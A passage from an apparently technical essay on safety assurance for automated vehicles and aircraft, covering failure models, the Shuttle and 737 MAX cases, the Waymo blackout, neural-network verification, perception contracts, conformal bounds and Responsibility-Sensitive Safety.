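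Timing and motion add to the difficulty. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, write that formal analyses of this kind usually cover a fixed set of faults and a small part of the system. They used a simulation of two cars on a 750-metre stretch of road to try to learn a model that included faults, but the learning procedure often never finished. Engineers also don't agree on a standard list of failures to put into such models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems alone.

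### Sensors, brakes and wings

Healthy computers can outvote a faulty one, but software cannot outvote a brake that has lost its fluid. Models of physical failures therefore usually limit the size of a failure. A sensor may be wrong by up to some distance $e$, it may miss up to $k$ readings in a row at intervals of $\Delta$ seconds, and the brakes may weaken to some minimum rate $b$. The stopping distance becomes

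$$d_{\text{stop}} = v(\tau + k\Delta) + \frac{v^2}{2b} + e$$

For the car at 15 m/s, with its delay of 0.3 s and braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance without sensor failures was 23.25 m. If the failure model allows a range error of 1 m and two missed readings at intervals of 0.1 s, the missed readings add 15 × 0.2 = 3 m and the range error adds 1 m, for a total of 27.25 m. With these extra 4 m, the guarantee still holds when those failures occur. If the sensor misses a third reading, in the worst case the car is 1.5 m short and hits the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s (15 km/h).

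Weak brakes add more to the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the car loses one of its two brake circuits and can slow at only 3 m/s². It then needs 46 m. The designer can make the car keep that distance on every trip, although circuits rarely fail, or limit its speed to about 11 m/s (40 km/h), at which 27.25 m is enough. If both circuits may fail together, no distance is enough, so the model has to exclude that case or the designer has to add another way to stop.

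A range sensor that may report any value raises the same problem, but here redundancy solves it. If the car has three sensors and at least two are correct to within 1 m, the middle reading is also correct to within 1 m, because it is either one of those two readings or lies between them. Adding two sensors therefore lets the car tolerate an arbitrary failure of any one of the three without keeping more distance.

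Selecting the middle reading is less reliable when several computers each do it separately. NASA describes a common design in which each computer also blocks any sensor that strays too far from the last accepted value. Because the computers read the sensors at slightly different moments, one may block the highest sensor and another the lowest when the readings are far apart. The computers may later select different values although neither is faulty. The designers added the blocking to tolerate a second sensor failure, but it can cause a disagreement that simply selecting the middle value would have avoided.

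An aircraft's failure model can affect even the design of its wings. Rushby describes a design that uses self-checking pairs to tolerate one computer failure and one actuator failure at the same time. Recovering control can take up to four control cycles, so the aircraft needs large, slow ailerons (the surfaces that roll it) instead of small, fast ones. These make the wing structurally worse, reduce the fuel it can hold and worsen the aircraft's handling. An alternative is to combine several coils or pistons in one actuator so that their forces average out, which amounts to a physical vote. Rushby leaves open how well this can work.

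### Byzantine failures in aircraft and spacecraft

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes a series of Byzantine failures in the digital controls of a major fly-by-wire airliner. According to a synopsis by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, the incidents nearly led to that type of aircraft being grounded. Many engineers had for years regarded such failures as mainly theoretical.

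A better-documented case occurred on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124. One of the Shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the others. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two began to disagree with each other. NASA reports that all four computers were healthy. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data.

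The crack lay across the path of the current, so the diode behaved like a capacitor and distorted the signal. Some bits became so weak that the computer with the least sensitive receiver stopped detecting them, and the others followed as the crack widened. An analyst would be unlikely to list "diode becomes capacitor" among the possible failures, but the Byzantine model covers it because it makes no assumption about what the faulty unit sends or why.

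This is the best evidence that a failure model can be both true and tractable without a list of physical causes. But the model did not protect the Shuttle, even though NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate the fault. NASA blames the procedures for detecting and removing faulty units, which were not designed to handle Byzantine failures correctly. The same weakness had appeared in a laboratory more than twenty years earlier, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a data line and the computers split two against two.

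### The Boeing 737 MAX

A much simpler failure led to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but the MCAS software, which could push the nose down, used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the sensor in use caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

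Engineers had for decades modelled sensors that report wrong values. If they had included this failure in a model of the aircraft, a search for minimal combinations of failures would have returned it on its own, unless the model also contained something that reliably corrected the error. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise the problem and counteract it quickly, so the single sensor failure looked like a combination of two failures, the sensor's and the pilots'.

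Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and keep MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison cannot show which sensor is correct, but it does not need to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The comparison still fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way. *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, makes the same point about voting between sensors in general. It adds that aircraft can also compare a reading with what should be happening at that stage of the flight. This helps catch shared faults because it does not rely only on the sensors that may have failed together.

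### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that the delays sometimes added to the congestion.

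A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 20 requests a minute, and each car waits where it is until it gets an answer. If each car normally asks once an hour, the team receives about 17 requests a minute and keeps up. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every ten minutes, the queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, because 200 cars generate the 20 requests a minute that the team can answer. The other 800 wait an average of 40 minutes each, even though no car or team member has malfunctioned.

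A model of one car would have treated a slow answer as a rare inconvenience and a stopped car as safe. But across the fleet, the slow answers had a shared cause, and the stopped cars blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

As the blackout continued, Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It then announced a software update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". If the update reduces the number of requests, a repeat is less likely. But as long as the cars share one team, any other event that makes many of them send requests at once could fill the queue again.

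## Bounding the errors of learned perception and control

A hardware failure model describes what a part may do once it breaks. But a neural network can steer a car into a pedestrian even when every chip works, because the fault lies in what the network learned. The broadest failure model lets the network output anything. This assumption always holds, and it is enough for a safety monitor that has its own reliable sensors. But if the monitor gets its distances from a learned camera system, the safety proof needs a limit on how wrong those distances can be. Researchers rarely state such limits, and it is not obvious that anyone can establish them.

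The difficulty depends on the network's input. A small control network might take a distance and a speed and return an acceleration. These inputs have physical meaning, so an engineer can write down every combination in which accelerating would be dangerous. A perception network takes an image, and nobody can write down which of the possible images contain a pedestrian. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) puts the number of possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, at about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰.

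### Proving a property of a network

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. For the stopping car, the network must not accelerate when the car has less room than condition $C$ requires, which is 24.87 m at 15 m/s and less at lower speeds. One query can therefore cover all speeds from 14 to 15 m/s and all distances up to 24.87 m, and further queries can cover the other speeds. A network that passes every query meets the condition of Platzer's theorem and needs no monitor to enforce it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* combines the two kinds of proof in this way.

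Most of the networks that tools can verify use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The rest of such a network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Once a verifier assumes, for each ReLU, whether its input is positive or negative, the whole network becomes linear and a standard algorithm can settle the query. An exact verifier has to account for every combination of these assumptions. A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, so the verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one individually.

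It does this by bound propagation, which computes limits on each number in the network from the limits on the numbers before it. The simplest version stores only a lowest and a highest value, and it can lose a lot of precision. Take

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [0, 1]$$

which is always 0. Interval bounds record that each term lies between 0 and 1, so the difference could be anything from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, and the result is [−1, 1]. The intervals do not record that the two terms are equal. If the specification requires $y$ to stay below 0.5, the tool raises a false alarm.

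Better tools bound each term by a linear formula in $x$. On this range ReLU($x$) is simply $x$, so $y = x - x = 0$ and the false alarm disappears. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the function bends at zero and no single line matches it. The tool can then use one line above it, $(x+1)/2$, and one below it, $x/2$. Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

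and by the same argument $y$ is at least −1/2. This is still too wide, but it is half the width of the interval bounds. If the tool now splits the problem at zero, it gets $x - x = 0$ on one side and $0 - 0 = 0$ on the other, which is exact. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and its cost depends on how many splits the tool needs.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2025 competition

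*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early exact verifier and tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible turning advisories. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some queries took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

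These queries have since become a standard test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a yearly contest whose 2025 edition gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries. (The next edition was due in July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.) Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, with networks of very different sizes:

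| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in the input | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds throughout a bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys up to ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
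| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same when one pixel, several or all of them change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make them as tight as possible. In the main track of 16 benchmarks it settled 2,575 queries, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The runner-up settled 2,437, and the tool with the fewest settled 1,101. The winner scored 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, but the organisers scored each tool against the best tool on each benchmark, so queries that no tool settled did not lower any score. The winner's 98% is therefore not the share of queries it solved. Even that share would be hard to interpret, since the CIFAR-100 benchmark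 excluded images that a basic method could verify.

The table also shows that a network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how much has been proved about it. The proofs about the small controllers cover all the situations that could arise within stated limits, while those about the large classifiers concern individual photographs.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

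In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took images for which an exact verifier had certified that no small change could alter the network's label. They then exploited floating-point error to construct small changes that did alter it. The verifiers were therefore unsound for the network as it ran in floating-point arithmetic.

The organisers of the 2025 competition faced a related problem, because some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to work on the organisers' machine, and three tools gave 62 wrong answers in total. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, five tools gave 495. SobolBox gave most of the wrong answers both times, which is unsurprising because it searches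 samples and does not prove its claims of safety. The other four tools with errors gave 58 wrong answers under the tolerant rule, and α,β-CROWN gave none under either rule.

For a controller, an engineer can handle most such errors by requiring a margin much larger than a millionth. But an attacker would look for the inputs where the margin is smallest. Kaulen and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, as theorem provers already do. They also added benchmarks with known answers. In one, every query has a well-hidden counterexample, so any claim of a proof suggests a bug in the verifier.

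### What to prove about an image

Most of the image benchmarks test pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to one photograph don't alter the network's answer. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian or any other object. The changes are often tiny. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, argue that pointwise robustness is no evidence that the whole system is robust. A network's output can be stable around every photograph in a test set and still be wrong, and the network can miss a pedestrian in the next photograph. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision networks intrinsically can't be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though they think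 engineers could in principle state such properties for other learned components, such as planners.

A benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway addresses this problem with a second network that generates the image the camera would see. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. The controller reads the generated image, so the two networks can be joined into one with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. The proof covers every image the second network can generate, but someone still has to show that what a camera sees on a real taxiway, for example on a wet evening, looks like one of those images.

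### Perception contracts

The remaining methods treat the camera and the network as one component that takes the true state of the world as input and outputs an estimate of it. Hsieh points out that this makes correctness easy to define. A car has one true distance from the lane's centre, and engineers can compare the estimate with it, whereas whether an image "contains a lane" may be ambiguous.

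A perception contract limits the error of that estimate, and the limit can vary with the state. Engineers can find this limit by working backwards from the safety proof. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and accelerates only if the estimated distance is at least 25.87 m, which is 1 m more than condition $C$ requires. If the true distance is 24.87 m or more, accelerating for one cycle is safe, so no error in the estimate can cause harm. Just below 24.87 m, the network may overestimate by less than 1 m. At 20 m, it may overestimate by less than 5.87 m, because the car will still brake. Underestimates only make the car brake unnecessarily. A network that misses a pedestrian at 60 m but detects her at 30 m satisfies this contract, while one that never detects her violates it.

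The proof establishes that the car is safe as long as the network satisfies the contract, but how often the network does so must be estimated from data. Hsieh tested networks against such contracts in simulation for a car following a lane, a farm robot following rows of corn, and a group of drones flying in formation. If a network satisfies its contract on all of 3,000 independently sampled images, then with 95% confidence it would violate the contract on fewer than one in 1,000 images from the same source.

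When the weather or the streets change, the estimate no longer applies, even though the theorem remains true. Successive camera frames are also far from independent. The next frame often corrects an isolated mistake, but if the network misses a pedestrian in one frame because of her clothing, it will probably miss her in the next.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction instead uses data to find a limit that the network's error will stay within with a chosen probability. Engineers then check whether the car is safe with errors up to that size.

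Suppose the designers collect 999 images with known true distances and rank the errors in the network's distance estimates from smallest to largest. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that its error is no larger than the 990th smallest of the original 999 is therefore at least 990/1000, or 99%. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 m, the designers add 0.8 m to the stopping distance.

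The 99% figure follows from a theorem that holds for networks of any size, while the 0.8 m figure comes from data. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, has a conformal option for networks that are too large for its other methods, but this option gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The theorem's 99% holds only on average over all images, so the errors in the remaining 1% can be of any size, and all of them might concern pedestrians at night. The theorem also applies to one image at a time. If a car takes eight readings while braking, the probability that at least one error exceeds the limit could be up to 8%. Engineers can get a limit that covers a whole trip by recording the largest error on each of 999 trips and ranking those errors, but each trip then counts as only one data point. For a limit that fails on at most one trip in a million, they would need at least 999,999 recorded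 trips.

If conditions shift, a new error is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the 99% guarantee lapses. The calculation doesn't show this, so a separate test has to detect the shift.

### Probabilistic abstractions, and a study of one

A fixed error limit treats a 0.7 m error as if it could happen every time. A probabilistic abstraction also records how often each error occurs, so a proof can reflect that large errors seldom occur in a row. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) builds such an abstraction in three steps and includes a test for changed conditions.

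The method first divides the possible states into small tiles. In each tile, it collects many of the perception system's estimates, counts how often each one occurs, and turns the counts into confidence intervals. This produces a model whose probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers. A program called a probabilistic model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those ranges. Given the data, one can be 95% confident that the system succeeds with at least that probability. The controller and the laws of motion have to be known, but the camera and the network can be black boxes.

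In the third step, the team collects data in a new environment and computes the probability that the error rates there lie within the old ranges. If that probability is high, the old guarantee applies there with that degree of confidence.

In their first experiment, which uses no camera, a simulated agent in a 12 × 12 area must come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting two barriers. Its only information about the waypoint's position is distorted by random noise. The team used 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. Model checking guaranteed a success probability of at least 69% from the far corner and at least 84% from the closest of ten starting points. In 1,000 simulated runs under unchanged conditions, the agent succeeded every time.

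The gap between 69% and 100% is conservatism. The abstraction covered every real path that the team checked, but only about a fifth of the transitions it allowed ever occurred. Tile size matters too. In a separate test the guaranteed probability rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% with tiles 0.75 wide and 99.98% with tiles 0.5 wide. (The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, which also used tiles 0.5 wide.)

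To simulate a change in conditions, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the agent's estimates. The agent succeeded in 50.5% of runs with an offset of 2.45 units and in 2.5% with an offset of 3. The confidence that the old model still applied was 0% in all ten shifted environments and between 65% and 78% in four unshifted ones. The two groups separated cleanly, but the shifts were large. The team left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because it could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model, but an operator would most need to detect gradual changes of that kind. The confidence values are also medians over all tiles, so the error rates in many tiles could have changed without affecting them. The theorem that extends the guarantee to a new environment applies to a more conservative measure than the median.

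The second experiment does use images. In the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture and another chooses the throttle. The noise was severe. In one example picture, it caused a position error of 0.25 on a track 1.8 units long. The model checker guaranteed success with a probability of at least 99.91%, but this was for starting points high on the slope with the car already at or near top speed, from which it needs only three or four steps. Those starting points avoid the hard part of the problem, which is getting out of the valley. The abstraction also computes the car's motion only from the corners of each tile, so it could miss something the throttle network does in between.

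Both experiments have only two state variables. Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation, because the number of tiles multiplies with each added variable. With 30 divisions per variable, two variables give 900 tiles and six give 729 million, and each tile needs its own data.

### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proof and sampling in one tool, since neither covers everything. Engineers divide a system into components and give each a contract. They support each contract with a proof in the theorem prover Lean, with simulations, or with a stated assumption, and the tool works out what follows for the whole system. If engineers retrain one component, they have to repeat only the evidence that depends on it.

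Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency-braking system that takes the middle reading of a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, only the camera can be wrong, so the middle reading is still accurate. They proved this, and the proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

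After eight hours, the tool guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of situations. Without the sensor guarantees, it reached 91.55% in the same time, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halves the maximum share of failures.

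Even with this improvement, 94.59% still allows a failure in about one situation in 18, partly because the tool adds up the possible failures of the components. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking works as specified with a probability of at least 99%, so no amount of sensor testing could have raised the total above 99%. The results also hold only for the simulator, and neither example contains a trained perception network. The simulated camera adds random noise to the true distance, which leaves out errors such as consistently failing to see a particular kind of pedestrian.

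### Vision-language-action models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In a January 2026 tutorial, the organisers of VNN-COMP named these models as a motivation for verification, but no benchmark in the 2025 contest used one. The closest were the small vision transformers, whose designers made them shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them. These transformers correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model released in 2024, has seven billion parameters, roughly 90,000 times as many as the small transformers.

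Contracts, conformal bounds and probabilistic abstractions all treat the network as a black box, so its size alone would not rule them out. But they compare an estimate with a true value, and a model that goes straight from pixels to movements may never output an estimate such as a distance. An instruction such as "clear the table" also has no single correct movement to compare with the model's output. Engineers could still test whether the whole system hits anything, but a proof would require them to assume that the model may command any movement, and to rely on a monitor whose own sensors have an error limit they can justify.

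## Bounding what other people and vehicles may do

Even perfect perception would show a car only where other people are now. A safety proof also needs limits on where they could be by the time the car has stopped. Engineers set these limits with a model of how people can move, but a model that covers every possible movement may leave the car no room to drive.

### How far other people can get

A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 2 m of her present position after one second, and within 6 m after three. The area of this reachable set grows ninefold, from about 13 to 113 m². A car's reachable set grows faster. If a car can speed up, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s², then after $t$ seconds it could be up to $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8t^2 = 4t^2$ metres from where it would have been if it had kept the same speed and direction, which is 4 m after one second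 and 36 m after three. Lanes are roughly 3.5 m wide, so an oncoming car could be in the wrong lane within a second.

*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2007) proposed that a car should run this kind of analysis while it drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reported test drives of the approach with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 2014 paper, a plan passes the check if the space the car may occupy never overlaps the space that another road user may occupy at the same moment.

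How often a plan can pass depends on how long the car needs to stop. At 15 m/s, the car from the earlier examples needs 0.3 s to react and 2.5 s to brake, and a pedestrian can walk 5.6 m in that time. If the car drives along a crowded pavement where people stand 1 m from its path, any of them could step in front of it within half a second. To guarantee that it hits nobody, the car must be able to stop in that time, which limits its speed to 1.2 m/s, or about 4 km/h. No speed is low enough to rule out collisions with oncoming cars, because they can hit a car that is standing still.

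Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe once its surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argue that uncertain predictions contribute little to the problem. Even with exact predictions of where each person would walk in the robot's absence, the planner might still find no gap in a dense crowd, because gaps open when people make room for one another. Their remedy is to include this cooperation in the robot's predictions.

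On a road, worst-case prediction can stop a car from moving even without a crowd, as the pavement example shows. The remedy is similar. The car has to assume that other people will behave reasonably, and any proof then depends on that assumption.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, express such assumptions as numbers in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. If the other cars steer into it, it cannot prevent a collision, and the only way to avoid such situations altogether is to stay in the parking lot. They therefore replace the goal of never being in an accident with the goal of never causing one.

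Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who had to allow for absolutely anything could not drive, so drivers allow for the worst that is reasonable. For a car following another, RSS defines this with four limits. The follower reacts within a time $\rho$, accelerates by at most $a$ until then, and afterwards brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The leader brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. If the follower's speed is $v_r$ and the leader's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

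$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\,\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The table gives each term for two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Follower sure of 4 m/s² | Follower sure of 6 m/s² |
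|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Distance the follower covers at its present speed before it reacts | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| $(v_r+\rho a)^2/2b_{\min}$ | Its braking distance from the resulting 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| $-v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ | Distance the leader covers while braking as hard as the model allows | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
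| $d_{\min}$ | Smallest safe gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

The last term is the distance the follower saves by assuming a limit on how hard the leader can brake. Without that limit, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary, and would need 25 m more.

The gap also determines how much traffic a road can carry. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at gaps of 43.2 m and about 2,500 at gaps of 23.9 m. So if followers can be guaranteed to brake only weakly, the road loses two-fifths of its capacity, even if their brakes nearly always perform better.

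When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the follower must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may keep accelerating at up to $a$ during the response time, but must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that the follower never hits the leader is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) makes the connection explicit by using the RSS distance as the switching condition and the proper response as the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof, in the prover KeYmaera X, that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. It also describes compiling the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and using that code to compare the model with a simulation.

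RSS stays tractable because a car can deal with its neighbours one at a time. It works out how much each neighbour restricts its acceleration and obeys the strictest limit. The rules must be defined carefully for this to work. If they also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, a car between a braking leader and a fast follower would have to brake and accelerate at the same time, and the verifier would have to consider all the vehicles together.

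### What RSS promises

A car that follows the distance rule never hits the car in front as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add similar limits on sideways movement and prove that if every car follows all these rules, no collisions occur on a multi-lane road, an outcome they call "utopia".

On a real road, some drivers will exceed the model's limits. Suppose the follower keeps the 23.9 m gap and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If everything else is as bad as the model allows, the gap is 5 m too short and the follower hits the stationary leader at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The outcome is usually better, because the other worst cases rarely occur together. If the follower is not accelerating when the leader brakes, and its own brakes achieve 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only 15 m. A conservative limit can therefore make up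 for an error in another, but the theorem does not cover such cases.

The limit on braking also assigns responsibility. Taken literally, the definition means that a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² for a child in the road has broken the rules towards the car behind. RSS requires the car behind to evade an accident if it can do so without causing another, but it may not have room.

The theorem also assumes that the car's parts work and that it measures distances correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using independent sensor systems to guard against sensing errors, and calculate that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this kind of calculation because it assumes that failures are independent.

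### Checking each plan against lawful traffic

Another way to limit what other people may do is to assume that they obey traffic law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines a car as legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever lawful action other road users take. The definition covers any lawful change of speed by an oncoming car, but not a swerve across a solid centre line.

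*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) describes a car that verifies each plan just before driving it, because there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance. An ordinary planner, which may be learned, proposes a path for the next few moments. The verifier computes everywhere that other road users could lawfully be at each instant. It then looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off the proposed path and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place, without entering any of those areas. If it finds one, the car starts along the proposed path; otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory verified in the previous round.

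The car therefore never sets off without a verified way to reach safety. The method also limits the growth of the reachable sets, because the verifier has to account for other vehicles' possible movements only until its own car is safe, not for the whole journey. Pek says earlier systems could not guarantee safety indefinitely, often had no alternative when a plan failed the check, and were too slow for planners that revise their plans 20 times a second.

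The team tested its method in simulations meant to closely resemble everyday traffic. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, published by the team's own university, TUM in Munich, the verifier prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive any worse. If the car also drives as well on real roads with the verifier as without it, that is a strong answer to the objection that worst-case reasoning immobilises a car. But these are the developers' own conclusions from simulation.

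Simulation also cannot establish how often real people follow the rules on which the guarantee depends. A driver who runs a red light is outside the model. Speeding is so common that a model in which nobody speeds would be false many times on an ordinary journey. A designer therefore has to decide how much lawbreaking to allow for, which again means choosing numbers.

### Ice, slopes and better brakes

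In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue that even the physical limits in RSS are hard to choose. Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research and at the time owned Mobileye, the company that developed RSS.

The follower can't know how hard the leader can brake, which depends on the leader's tyres, any modifications and even the strength of the driver's leg. A boulder that falls in front of the leader can stop it faster than any brakes. The follower's braking is uncertain too, because brakes fade when they overheat and work less well when wet. A 10% downhill slope takes away about 1 m/s² of braking. If the follower is on such a slope and the leader has reached level ground, the safe gap in the example rises from 23.9 m to about 32 m. In a bend, tyres that can supply 8 m/s² in total and use 5 to hold the car on its path have only about 6.2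 left for braking. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared track while the follower's wheels are on ice slightly to one side.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap required between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different conditions. The gap is 1.4 m if the follower has excellent brakes and the leader very poor ones. In a more ordinary case, where the follower can brake at 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity and the leader at up to 1.0 times, it is 40.5 m. For a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip, it is 727 m. A car that always kept the longest of these gaps would satisfy the theorem in every condition they considered, but other drivers would be unlikely to tolerate it on a dry road.

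They also found a case where the formula gives too small a gap. Suppose the follower is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² or more and the leader can brake at 4 m/s² at most, with the other numbers as in the table. The follower's stopping distance is then shorter than the leader's, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the follower speeds up during its half-second response while the leader is already slowing down, and the gap shrinks by 2.4 m before the follower's stronger brakes take effect. The original proof compares only the starting gap with the gap after both cars have stopped. This is enough if the leader has the stronger brakes, but that condition is only assumed in passing in the proof and is not stated in the formula. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

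Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different limits for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop this idea into micro-operational design domains. Each is a narrow set of conditions, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, with its own proved gap. The car estimates which set applies and switches to another when conditions change. They prefer this to putting probabilities into the formula, which would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because that "simply buries the problem".

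The same method could help with people the car cannot see. The car could drive normally past parked cars in the middle of the night, more carefully when children are nearby, and very slowly once a ball has rolled into the street. Traffic would stop if it treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out.

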